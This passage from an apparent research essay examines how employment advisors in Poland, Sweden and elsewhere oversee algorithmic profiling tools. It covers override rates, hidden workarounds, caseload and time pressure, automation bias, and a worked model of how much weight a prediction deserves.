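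The usual figure for how often advisors overrode the result is 0.58%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, give it as a share of all profilings and cite a 2015 letter from the ministry to the heads of employment offices, but they don't say which months it covers. Profiling began on 27 May 2014 and lasted five years, so the figure can cover at most the first year and a half. During that early period, offices had to profile everyone already on their books as well as new arrivals.

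Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, drawing on later research, put corrections "below 4 per cent". The two figures are compatible, but the gap between them matters. If one profile in five was wrong, formal overrides caught at most 3% of the errors at the lower rate and 20% at the higher one.

Advisors changed only 0.58% of profiles, but 49.3% of advisors had changed at least one. These figures are compatible because, at that rate, an advisor who profiled 300 people would have changed fewer than two profiles. Many advisors therefore knew about the option and had used it, but they kept it for rare cases.

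### Changing the answers instead

Override statistics also miss anything an advisor did before the software produced a result. Suppose the cook's other answers add up to 55 points, and the advisor asks whether the cook expects to find work on her own soon. The cook replies, "Well, that's what I've come to you for." The advisor can tick that the cook has a chance but needs support, which scores 0 and leaves her in profile II, or that the office should find her work, which scores 7 and takes her to 62, into profile III. (This example simply adds the points, although the software also applied coefficients.) Either way, the advisor has decided what help the cook can get but is recorded as accepting the algorithm's result.

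Many answers called for this kind of judgement. People said they would move abroad or commute for three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the advisor had to decide whether that counted as willingness. The question about obstacles to work had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One advisor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought only the missing address put employers off, and poor job-search skills if the problem was hygiene. An advisor at another office looked for a listed obstacle that might go with homelessness, such as poor health. Some staff made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

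According to AlgorithmWatch, some advisors adjusted the result to what the jobseeker wanted. The questionnaire also leaked and circulated online, and Flaszyńska describes jobseekers who gave the answers that led to profile III so that the office would leave them alone.

The limit on detection therefore applies only to formal overrides. Advisors may have prevented many more errors, or added some, while filling in the questionnaire, but nobody can tell from the records. In Sweden, by contrast, researchers could count how often a corrected input changed the recommendation. The Polish workaround helped or harmed one person at a time and caused the ministry's data to overstate how satisfied advisors were with the algorithm.

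### Why advisors seldom overrode the result

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, combined interviews, documents and statistics and found that Polish staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it. They attribute this reluctance to policy, working conditions and the hidden workarounds. Too much trust in the computer therefore doesn't explain the low rate well.

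*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) develops this into a framework for studying oversight by frontline staff, drawing on research into how officials apply policy face to face and how people work with computers. This mixed-methods study of the Polish system sorts the influences on oversight into four groups: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The earlier Polish research supplies examples of each, though some would fit in more than one group.

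The ministry wanted advisors to have the final say, but it also wanted every office to decide in the same way. An advisor who often overruled the algorithm undermined the second aim, and the ministry could see that she was doing it. Offices that got more people into jobs also received extra funds, which they could pay out as bonuses. Staff were badly paid, and Flaszyńska writes that many thought of the bonus as an extra month's salary. The bonuses encouraged offices to use their programmes for the most promising people, which one senior manager called "picking raisins", and gave them little reason to move a difficult case from profile III to profile II.

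AlgorithmWatch reports that advisors lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Many offices let the computer decide, while others treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. Disagreeing could also create more work. At one office, advisors met people in profile III as rarely as twice a year and people in profile II up to once a week, so moving someone from profile III to profile II required a justification and could add many meetings over the following months. An advisor there told the researchers that she was glad not to have to look after the third group, because it left her time for people she could help.

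Professionalism includes whether advisors regard the decision as their own. Flaszyńska criticizes staff for complaining that a profile prevented them from helping someone when, she argues, they had assigned the profile themselves and could change it. She blames their training, which did too little to explain that the tool was there to assist them and left many unprepared for difficult conversations. Her criticism is fair as far as the formal rules go. But she also concedes that individual advisors had limited independence, and advisors who hesitate to change a profile in front of a supervisor have less power to disagree than the rules suggest.

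The software created further obstacles. It required an answer to every question, provided only fixed lists of options for describing people's complicated circumstances, and required a written explanation only from advisors who disagreed with its recommendation.

It is hard to say which of these influences mattered most. Every office worked under the same law and used the same software, so comparing offices can show the effect of local management but not of the green message or the justification box. Removing just one obstacle might have changed very little.

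### The end of profiling

The ministry surveyed employment offices in spring 2016, and 327 replied. Flaszyńska reports that 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better, and another 21.4% found it hard to say. Four in five wanted the rules changed. The strongest complaint, shared by 87.8%, was that the law assigned the wrong kinds of help to the profiles. 54.1% found the system so inflexible that it sometimes kept them from acting effectively. These complaints suggest that offices did not see overriding as a practical remedy.

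Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found that jobseekers at most of the offices it inspected had trouble understanding some questions. Staff were unsure how to interpret the listed answers, and the auditors warned that this could lead to jobseekers getting the wrong profile.

On 6 June 2018, in a case brought by the Human Rights Commissioner, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled unanimously that provisions on profiling were unconstitutional because Parliament had let the minister decide which personal data the system used instead of specifying them in the statute. The Tribunal's objection did not depend on whether advisors really reviewed the results, so in principle the government could have met it by moving the list of data into the statute. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that the software would still have applied a fixed formula instead of the individual assessment the law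 described.

Parliament instead abolished profiling with an act of 26 April 2019, and offices stopped assigning profiles on 15 June. The questionnaire remained as an optional aid whose advice advisors could ignore, whereas the assigned profile had been a default that was hard to change. The formula for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work stayed the same, but advisors no longer had to calculate a score, could write answers in their own words, and could offer anyone any form of help the law provided.

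In January 2020 Flaszyńska asked all 340 offices whether they could still identify people far from the labour market. All 317 that replied said yes, and one had replaced the profiles with letters of its own. This is weak evidence that the change did no harm, since few offices would admit to losing track of their clients and unemployment was low at the time. But it does suggest the offices hadn't much missed the compulsory profile.

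### When disagreement requires a reason or approval

In Sweden, as Rambjer describes, an advisor needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance against the recommendation, but only had to state a reason to take someone out of it. Job search assistance costs money, so the stricter rule protected the budget. It also made it harder for advisors to help someone wrongly left to search alone than to remove someone wrongly given assistance.

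Swedish advisors nevertheless overrode about 13.5% of recommendations, many times the Polish rate. Some of these overrides must have moved jobseekers toward more help, because only about a tenth of recommendations were for anything other than independent search. Even if advisors had rejected every one of those, the remaining overrides, roughly 3.5% of all recommendations, would have been of recommendations for independent search.

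Child-protection workers in Allegheny County also needed a supervisor's consent to drop a mandatory flag, yet they dropped about a third of them. Neither example shows that requiring approval improved decisions, because nobody compared it with letting staff decide alone. But together they make it unlikely that having to give reasons alone explains the Polish rate. Polish advisors also faced central monitoring and had an easier way to get the profile they wanted.

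There is a respectable argument for making overrides somewhat costly. If an advisor has to write a reason, she will probably drop her weakest objections first. Take the two invented offices again, and suppose a new rule cuts the overrides in both from 130 to 36, the best number for the north office. If advisors keep the ones they are most confident about, the same signal detection model as before gives these results:

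| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the rule | 210 | 110 |
| Correct overrides that remain | 21 | 35 |
| Mistaken overrides that remain | 15 | 1 |
| Errors after the rule | 194 | 166 |

The rule helps the north office, where most overrides were mistakes, but seriously harms the south office, where most were right. A service can't tell whether to discourage overrides unless it knows whether its own advisors' overrides are usually right.

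The calculation assumes that advisors get no better at spotting errors. Supporters of written reasons hope advisors will improve, because someone who has to explain a decision may look at the file again. That is plausible, but the Polish and Swedish rules applied to everyone, so there is no comparison group to test it. The calculation also assumes that advisors will still raise their strongest objections. But an advisor may give up a good objection because her supervisor is difficult, or because what she noticed in the conversation is hard to put into writing.

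Written reasons are more clearly useful after the decision. The Polish ministry analysed advisors' explanations for the profiles they changed in 2014, and researchers in Sweden can compare advisors' reasons with what later happened to the jobseekers. These records are most useful when advisors give their real reasons, which they are less likely to do if they expect the record to be used against them.

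A service could keep this benefit without making disagreement more work than agreement by asking for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, including those in which the advisor accepts the recommendation. It could then test whether giving reasons improves care by comparing how many planted errors advisors catch with and without the request. Even a short reason takes time to write, though, and an advisor with a full waiting room may accept the recommendation to get to the next person sooner.

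## Time and caseloads

Suppose the system recommends independent search for the cook, and her advisor wants to check this properly. The advisor has to read the cook's record, including earlier periods of unemployment and any notes by colleagues. She has to ask about things the record leaves out, such as whether the cook's back still allows her to stand in a kitchen all day. Then she has to compare the alternatives by finding out which courses have places, when they start and how far away they are. If she overrides the recommendation, she may also have to write down why. If reading takes 4 minutes, questions 6, comparing 3 and writing 2, the full check takes 15 minutes. A glance at the recommendation and the main facts takes perhaps 3.

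These figures are illustrative, and the questions overlap with the conversation she would have had anyway. Whether she has time for the other 12 minutes depends on how many people she has to see.

### How much time advisors have

Figures for caseloads (jobseekers per advisor) are easier to find than figures for the length of meetings, but for Bulgaria there is enough information to estimate meeting length. According to the OECD's *Unlocking staff potential at the NEA through strategic resource use*, advisors at the National Employment Agency have 115 jobseekers each on average, which is in line with EU standards. In November 2023, advisors handled 113 visits in the median office, 195 in the busiest tenth of offices and 61 in the quietest tenth.

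The OECD also asked about 600 frontline staff how they divide their working time. Consultations at registration or for an action plan took 14.3% of it, and meetings to monitor the plan took 12%. For an advisor who works 160 hours a month, that is about 42 hours of meetings. This allows 22 minutes per visit in the median office, 13 in the busiest offices and 41 in the quietest. The estimate is rough because it assumes that all visits are meetings of these two kinds and that staff in busy offices divide their time like everyone else. Still, in the busiest offices a 15-minute check would take longer than the whole visit. German advisors have much more time, with an hour for the first interview.

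*Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a report for the European Commission, gives caseloads for advisors who work with young people. The last column below is a calculation of how many minutes per month each client could have if these advisors, too, spent 42 hours a month in meetings.

| Country | Clients per youth advisor, 2025 | Meeting minutes per client per month |
|---|---|---|
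| Slovakia | 39 | 65 |
| Norway | 55 | 46 |
| Bulgaria | 70 | 36 |
| Malta | 150 | 17 |
| Czechia | 174 | 15 |
| Luxembourg | 220 | 11 |

Malta has only three such advisors, so one resignation would change its caseload figure a lot. Helsinki Times' *Employment advisors under pressure with record jobseeker loads* reports that caseload figures can also mislead because some Finnish regions register a whole team's clients under one advisor, which inflates the ratio. The article gives 100 jobseekers per advisor as a reasonable number.

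Finland's experience also suggests that keeping service plans up to date may be the first task to suffer when an office is overloaded. Finnish municipalities took over employment services at the start of 2025, while unemployment was rising strongly. The KEHA Centre, a state agency that monitors the services, reports that the number of up-to-date service plans then dropped significantly, though most regions had improved by April. The reorganisation may have caused much of the drop.

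### Twelve cases in an hour

Imagine an advisor with 12 cases and 60 minutes for checking recommendations. Twelve glances take 36 minutes and leave 24. Turning a glance into a full check takes another 12 minutes, so she can do this twice, and one case in six gets a real examination. With n cases and T minutes,

full checks = (T − 3n) / 12

With 16 cases, an advisor needs 48 minutes to glance at them all, which leaves time for one full check. With 12 cases she can fully check two, so a third more cases cuts the share she examines fully from one in six to one in sixteen. With 20 cases, she only has time to glance at each one.

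How many errors the two full checks catch depends on which cases she picks. Over five such hours, she sees 60 cases and fully checks 10. If the tool gets 20% wrong, as in the earlier examples, 12 of the 60 recommendations are wrong. For simplicity, we assume that a full check always reveals an error and a glance never does. If she picks at random, she finds 2 of the 12 on average. If her glances guide her well enough that half her picks are wrong recommendations, she finds 5. With perfect picks, she finds 10 and misses 2. With the same effort, she finds none if she happens to pick only sound recommendations.

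If the advisor picked cases at random, she would need 84 minutes per dozen cases instead of 60 to find even four errors. Choosing cases better can therefore help her find more errors than having 40% more time would.

An advisor in a hurry may review the short files because she can finish them, or the files of the jobseekers who complain most, who aren't necessarily those the tool has misjudged. Better reasons to review a file are contradictory entries, a health problem in the notes that is missing from the form, or a score close to the cutoff. Swedish advisors in 2022 couldn't check for close scores because they saw only the category. A few random checks are still worth keeping because they reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for.

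So far the advisor has glanced at all 12 files before choosing which to check fully. If jobseekers arrive one after another, she must decide whether to check each file fully before she has seen the rest. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a caseworker can override a default only a limited number of times. The best policy is to use an override when the gain exceeds the value of keeping it for later, and the same reasoning applies to full checks.

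Suppose an advisor has time for only one more full check. A glance at each case lets her score the likely benefit of checking it from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. If one more jobseeker is still to come, she should check the current one if the score is above 50, the average for the next case. The threshold rises to 62.5 if two more are to come, and to about 70 if three are.

The bar for checking a case also depends on how much the benefit of checking varies between cases. If a few cases matter a great deal and most hardly matter, the advisor does better to wait for those few, but if the cases are much alike, she may as well check early. Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers there overrode a reconstructed baseline rule most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. They could have been using up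 a limited allowance, but the researchers note that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern.

### What people do when they are rushed

The example assumes that an advisor short of time checks fewer cases. Experiments suggest she may also follow more bad advice in the cases she does check. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants in the United States to solve puzzles by prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed the alien's symptoms and rules for finding the right medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of puzzles, a passable one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Participants under time pressure saw two countdown clocks, one for the whole session and one for a suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. They could keep working after the 60 seconds ran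 out, but the numbers on the puzzle clock turned red.

In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with clocks and some without. One group got no advice, one saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, one had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, and one got a mixture. The best medicine scored 100% and a passable one 50%.

| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
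|---|---|---|
| No advice: average score | 66% | 51% |
| Advice first: average score | 77% | 74% |
| Advice first: wrong or merely passable advice followed | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first: average score | 79% | 76% |
| Own answer first: wrong or merely passable advice followed | 36% | 44% |

When participants saw the advice first, they rejected 59% of the poor recommendations if they had time and 41% if they were rushed. Their scores fell much less, probably because they also followed more of the good advice when rushed. But the AI would have scored 70% by itself, so the humans' contribution shrank from 7 points to 4, while the advantage of having advice grew from 11 points to 23. A manager who looks only at average results would conclude that the tool is most useful when staff are in a hurry, even though that is when they catch the fewest of its mistakes.

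An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 participants, found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure. Each participant alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a clock, and people who had worked against the clock kept up the pace after it was removed. If advisors do the same, they will keep working at the faster pace in a quiet week that follows a busy month.

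Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which participants always answered first and saw the advice afterwards. Less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, and less time for reconsidering usually reduced it. Hurried people may stick with whichever answer came first, which would explain both sets of results. If so, a service could protect its advisors' judgement by having them record a view before the recommendation appears. In the alien puzzles, working in this order took rushed participants 55 seconds instead of 41, about a third longer, and an overloaded office may not have the extra time.

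Two other experiments had similar results to the alien puzzles. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, a small difference across 560 assessments. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also found that people short of time relied more on the advice and became less accurate. But taking longer does not guarantee a better check. When the pressure came from the threat of losing money instead, participants spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, yet overall they still used it less well.

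None of these tasks is much like an advisor's meeting. Each alien puzzle had a best answer, and everything needed to find it was on the screen. An advisor can ask questions, knows the local employers, and often cannot find out whether she was right. Her time pressure comes from a full waiting room, and she can sometimes postpone a decision to the next appointment. Swaroop and colleagues say they don't know whether experts under time pressure would behave like their participants. Advisors under time pressure probably also accept more of the bad advice that appears first, but there is no reason to expect the same 18-point rise.

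### What happens when services hire more advisors

Several European services have tested smaller caseloads, and jobseekers' results mostly improved. In 2007, Germany's Federal Employment Agency placed 490 additional advisors in 14 of its 779 local offices. Each advisor there had about 40 benefit recipients, compared with about 100 elsewhere. In *Do Lower Caseloads Improve the Performance of Public Employment Services?*, Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues (2016) matched these offices with similar ones and compared how the two groups changed. In the pilot offices, the share of unemployed people who found a regular job each month was 1 to 1.5 percentage points higher, an increase of 11 to 15%. In an earlier version of the analysis, Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues (2011) estimated that savings on benefits covered the extra salaries after about ten months.

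The agency didn't choose the offices at random, though. It also set them new targets and had them assign at least 30% of their advisors to finding vacancies, compared with about 20% elsewhere. Smaller caseloads may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

A 2015 trial in Vienna isolates the effect better, because an employment office divided its harder-to-place clients by month of birth. Those born from January to March got advisors with about 100 clients each, and the rest got advisors with about 260. The first group had two-thirds more contacts with their advisors and more than twice as many job proposals, and they left unemployment 62 days sooner on average. Many did not leave for a job, however. Over two years, the first group spent 16 more days in work than the others, but also 20 more days neither working nor registered as unemployed. Advisors with fewer clients also suspended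 benefits more often, so some people may have left to escape the pressure. For women and foreign citizens, the only significant increase was in time outside the labour force.

*Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Early Meetings and Activation* (Maibom, Rosholm and Svarer, 2017) analysed three experiments in Denmark and found that frequent individual meetings early in unemployment raised employment in the medium and long run, while group meetings had no significant effect. Martin Bækgaard and colleagues studied the long-term effects of active employment programmes. According to Aarhus University's summary, *Inequalities in active employment programmes*, the programmes probably helped the more resourceful unemployed but did not improve the job chances of the less resourceful, many more of whom ended up on permanent public support. A profiling tool would often give these less resourceful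 people priority for help.

These studies tested the effect of more staff and more contact, not the review of recommendations. Advisors may have got people into work through better vacancies, closer monitoring or encouragement, without correcting any of a model's errors. In Vienna, the researchers found that the extra time went into meetings, job proposals, programme places and sanctions, but they did not measure whether advisors checked assessments more carefully.

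The Danish experiments also suggest that time spent checking recommendations could otherwise go to useful meetings with jobseekers. In the twelve-case example, five random full checks take 60 extra minutes and find one error. That is nearly as long as three visits to a median Bulgarian office. If the advisor chooses which cases to check and half of them contain errors, finding each error takes 24 minutes, or about one visit. Correcting the recommendation may be worth three meetings if the cook would otherwise miss a training course that gets her a job. It is probably not worth that much time for someone close to a cutoff who would do equally well on either side.

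### Where the saved time goes

Services often want digital tools to save advisors' time, which can conflict with relying on advisors to check the tools' recommendations. Suppose an advisor takes 240 minutes to assess 12 cases unaided. With a tool, she spends 3 minutes glancing at each recommendation and another 12 minutes on each one she checks fully. If she fully checks two cases, the work takes 60 minutes, and the tool appears to save three-quarters of her time. If she fully checks all 12, the work takes 180 minutes and the saving falls to a quarter. A service that has budgeted for the larger saving has, in effect, decided that advisors will fully check one case in six, regardless of its guidelines on careful review. If it let her spend 60 of the 180 minutes saved on further checks, she could fully check seven cases instead of two.

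The conflict is much weaker when a tool saves time on data entry rather than on judgement. Bulgarian frontline staff spend 13.1% of their time, or about 21 hours in a 160-hour month, entering information into the national database, and the OECD notes that they often have to enter the same data several times. Automating all of this work would free enough time to replace about 105 glances with full checks, nearly one for every visit in the median office. The OECD recommends such tools to Bulgaria so that advisors can concentrate on counselling.

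However, advisors have to keep the time that AI tools save. Half of the public employment services in OECD countries now use AI, and it is changing their staff's daily work, according to the OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services*. Over roughly the same period, between 2023 and 2025, staff numbers fell in 20 European services and rose in 12, Jalvingh and colleagues report. Budget cuts were among the reasons for the changes, and the figures don't show that AI replaced anyone. But if a service cuts posts as fast as its tools save hours, the remaining advisors have no more time for each jobseeker than before.

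A service could measure how a tool changes its staff's use of time by surveying them before and after introducing it. The survey would need to include a separate question about time spent checking recommendations. The Bulgarian survey divided the working month into nine kinds of task, including consultations and referral letters, but none of them was checking recommendations.

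## Automation bias and selective use of advice

An advisor with plenty of time can still give a recommendation too much weight. This is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, it leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems the system did not flag.

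Suppose the cook's record still shows a back injury that healed years ago, so the system recommends intensive support. The advisor makes the first error by assigning her to it even though she mentions that she has two interviews next week. Now suppose her back is bad but the record doesn't show it, so the system recommends independent search. The advisor makes the second error by never asking about her health, because nothing on the screen suggests a problem. This error is easy to make in a service like Sweden's, where most recommendations in 2022 were for independent search and so gave advisors no reason for concern.

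### What is and isn't automation bias

An advisor who follows a wrong recommendation is not necessarily showing automation bias. A tool might be right in 80% of cases when she alone would be right in 65%. If she cannot tell which cases the tool gets wrong, she does best to follow it every time. Her reliance is then justified, even though she will repeat all the tool's mistakes. Her review adds nothing, but that problem is separate from automation bias.

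Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has already seen, whoever supplied it. An advisor who has just read "240 days" may guess higher than she otherwise would, even if a colleague wrote the figure. Researchers can separate anchoring from automation bias by giving all participants the same advice but telling some that it comes from an algorithm and others that it comes from a human expert.

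Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes and discounting it otherwise. An advisor who thinks nobody hires cooks over 50 may accept a pessimistic forecast for an older cook but question the same forecast for a 25-year-old.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, but researchers measure it in different ways. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, treat it as the extreme case in which someone ignores predictions completely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts every failure to follow correct advice. On that measure, an advisor who carefully considers a correct prediction but rejects it counts as averse to algorithms, although she may have misjudged the case.

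### How much weight a prediction deserves

Arni and Körtner write an advisor's belief after seeing a prediction as

revised belief = λ·(own belief) + (1 − λ)·(prediction)

where λ is between 0 and 1. An advisor with λ = 1 ignores the prediction, and one with λ = 0 adopts it outright.

The best λ depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Let σ_b be the typical error (the standard deviation) of the advisor's own estimates and σ_p that of the predictions. If neither is too high or too low on average, and their errors are independent, the variance of the revised belief's error is

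λ²σ_b² + (1 − λ)²σ_p²

which is smallest when

λ = σ_p² / (σ_b² + σ_p²)

So the less accurate the prediction is compared with her own estimate, the more she should trust herself.

Suppose the advisor expects the cook to find work in 120 days, and the errors in her estimates have a standard deviation of 60 days. The system predicts 240 days, and its errors have a standard deviation of 90 days. The best value of λ, the weight on the advisor's estimate, is 8,100 / (3,600 + 8,100), or about 0.69.

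| λ | Revised estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (adopts the prediction) | 240 days | 90 days |
| 0.2 | 216 days | 73 days |
| 0.5 | 180 days | 54 days |
| 0.69 (best) | 157 days | 50 days |
| 1 (ignores the prediction) | 120 days | 60 days |

An advisor with λ = 0.2 relies on the tool so heavily that she would do better to ignore it, though ignoring it would still waste useful information. She has a lot of leeway, because any λ between about 0.38 and 1 gives an estimate that is more accurate than her own unaided one.

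Suppose the service offers coaching to people it expects to be out of work for more than 180 days. With λ = 0.2, the advisor sends the cook to coaching. She recommends independent search with either λ = 0.69 or λ = 1, so nobody could tell from that recommendation alone whether she weighed the prediction properly or never read it.

Assuming independent errors overstates the tool's value. Advisors and models both use age, education and past unemployment, so they will often make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best λ in this example rises to 0.86 and the revised estimate falls to 137 days. At a correlation of two-thirds, the best λ reaches 1 and the prediction adds nothing. A tool therefore helps an advisor most when it uses information that she doesn't have or would struggle to combine herself.

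Averaging doesn't remove an error that both estimates share. If both are 50 days too optimistic on average, any weighted average of them will be too.

The advisor also has to guess λ, since she normally doesn't know how accurate the predictions are. In Arni and Körtner's trial in Fribourg, advisors' beliefs moved only modestly towards the predictions. This was sensible because the advisors' own forecasts, though poor, were more informative than the algorithm's.

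### Experiments on how officials take advice

In two survey experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the prediction when they were told it came from an algorithm, so neither experiment found automation bias. However, the experiments tested only whether people favour algorithms over human experts, and participants could still have given both too much weight.

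The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice. This pattern would be hard to see in an employment service's overall figures. For example, a tool might recommend intensive support for 100 jobseekers from a minority and 100 similar jobseekers from the majority. If an advisor overrode 5 recommendations in the first group and 21 in the second, her overall override rate would be an unremarkable 13%. To notice the difference, the service would have to compare the rates for similar people in each group. The experiments used survey questions rather than real decisions, so they show that the risk exists but not how often officials act this way at work.

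In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement, and adding explanations did not affect their trust. The researchers think this allows officers to correct a faulty system but also makes a fair system unlikely to correct a biased officer.

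Some extra doubt about surprising advice is reasonable. If a forecast is far from what an experienced advisor expects, someone may have entered the wrong occupation. But her surprise should lead her to check the forecast, and she should be as ready to check an unexpectedly gloomy forecast as an unexpectedly hopeful one.

*What is Human in Judgment?* found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 1,592 members of the general public both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The gap between the two kinds of error depends partly on how often the advice was right, because people who get mostly good advice have more opportunities to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Comparing the two error rates therefore isn't enough to show whether people gave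 the advice too little weight.

### Swedish advisors and experience

In 2012, ten years before the tool that Rambjer studied, the Swedish service introduced a simpler one. Advisors had to ask each new jobseeker a set list of questions. The tool then estimated the risk of long-term unemployment and gave a grade from one (no need for early help) to four (early help probably needed). Advisors could depart from the recommendation if they explained why in writing. According to the instructions, the tool did not replace their professional judgement, yet 82% of local managers thought it fairly or very important that their staff generally follow it.

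For *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats*, Assadi and Lundin (2015) surveyed a random sample of 3,000 advisors in late 2013, and 1,970 replied. Among those who worked with the tool, 69% said they used it always or almost always, and 70% said they considered its recommendations rather or very carefully. But 36% said their decision matched the recommendation in fewer than half of cases, and 12% said it never or almost never did.

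Advisors followed more than 86% of recommendations in 2022, far more than they reported in 2013, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The 2013 figure comes from advisors' own accounts and the 2022 figure from records. The middle grades of the 2012 tool were also vague, so each advisor had to decide what counted as following them. In 2022, advisors may often have chosen the usual recommendation anyway, and some overrides needed a committee's approval. Still, the 2013 answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that advisors automatically follow the computer's recommendations.

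Experienced advisors relied on the tool less. The probability that an advisor always used the tool, considered its recommendation carefully, or followed it in most cases was about half a percentage point lower for each additional year in the job. That adds up to a difference of about 10 points between a newcomer and an advisor with 20 years' experience. The decline was steeper among men, at 1.1 points a year for using the tool, compared with 0.4 among women. Assadi and Lundin could not explain this difference.

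Assadi and Lundin compared different advisors at one point in time, so the pattern may partly reflect who stays in the job. People who trust their own judgement might be more likely to stay for 20 years. When Assadi and Lundin left out advisors hired after the tool arrived, the estimates shrank slightly and two of the three were no longer statistically significant, but the sample was also almost 30% smaller.

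Their interviews with 23 advisors make it more plausible that experience affects how advisors use the tool. One senior advisor said she had met so many people that she could assess someone quickly without it. Another said its result made no difference if he thought a jobseeker needed help. A newcomer said she would go along with the tool's "no" if she had nothing to back up her own view that a jobseeker needed early help. Having to explain an override seems to have deterred the advisors who were least sure of themselves.

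The interviews show that advisors become more confident with experience, but their accuracy may not improve. In the cook's example, an advisor is right to raise λ from 0.69 to 0.8 only if her typical error has fallen from 60 days to 45. If she rarely hears what happened to former clients, she could work for decades without finding out whether her error has fallen.

### Do advisors generally defer to the machine?

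Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these documents call for. He found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and when they cite research on how people use algorithms, they mostly worry about over-reliance. In his view, such policies give false reassurance and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a bad algorithm to frontline staff. He wants agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit this evidence to public review.

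Green mainly claims that human oversight is unreliable, which is broader than the claim that people defer to algorithms. An advisor who ignores every recommendation, good or bad, is also unreliable. Research on officials at work supports the broader claim better than the narrower one.

Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed public officials about how they used algorithmic tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement. Some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews may understate deference, since few professionals will admit to letting a computer decide for them, but recorded discussions also suggest that deference is uncommon. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded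 those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they rarely changed the decision. They explained the conflict by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors and didn't account for context, but they didn't object to the algorithm on principle.

These explanations may well have been correct, since the same weaknesses affect employment tools. But a caseworker can say of any family that the algorithm lacks context, so the objection is only useful if she can name a missing fact and say whether it should raise or lower the score.

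Experiments that find deference often use participants who have little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used specialists on tasks from their own field. The studies that reported automation bias among specialists doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of it. This pattern deserves attention, but 13 studies that also differed in other ways cannot establish that a lack of stake or expertise causes automation bias.

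The same survey gives a reason why employment advisors might be more susceptible to automation bias than other specialists. Most of the studies that found the bias asked participants to predict something, and people may rely on advice more when a task is hard. Predicting how long a stranger will be unemployed is very hard. Even long experience may not protect recruiters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites evidence that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a higher-quality AI.

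The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effect of effort is consistent with the low override rate in Poland, where advisors had to write a justification only if they disagreed. However, the adjusted answers there show that there can be a good deal of disagreement even when the override rate is low.

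Whether advisors defer to a recommendation seems to depend on the job they are doing. They are more likely to accept it if they have not yet formed a view, find the question hard and face extra work if they disagree. An advisor who has just spent an hour talking to a jobseeker, as advisors do in Germany, will probably already have a view. The greater danger may then be that she hardly looks at the recommendation.

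### Getting advisors to weigh advice better

Because some advisors rely on a tool too much and others too little, a remedy that works for the first group can harm the second. A service can find out which problem it has by asking advisors to record their own estimate, then showing the prediction, then asking for a final estimate. The weight is

λ = (final estimate − prediction) / (own estimate − prediction)

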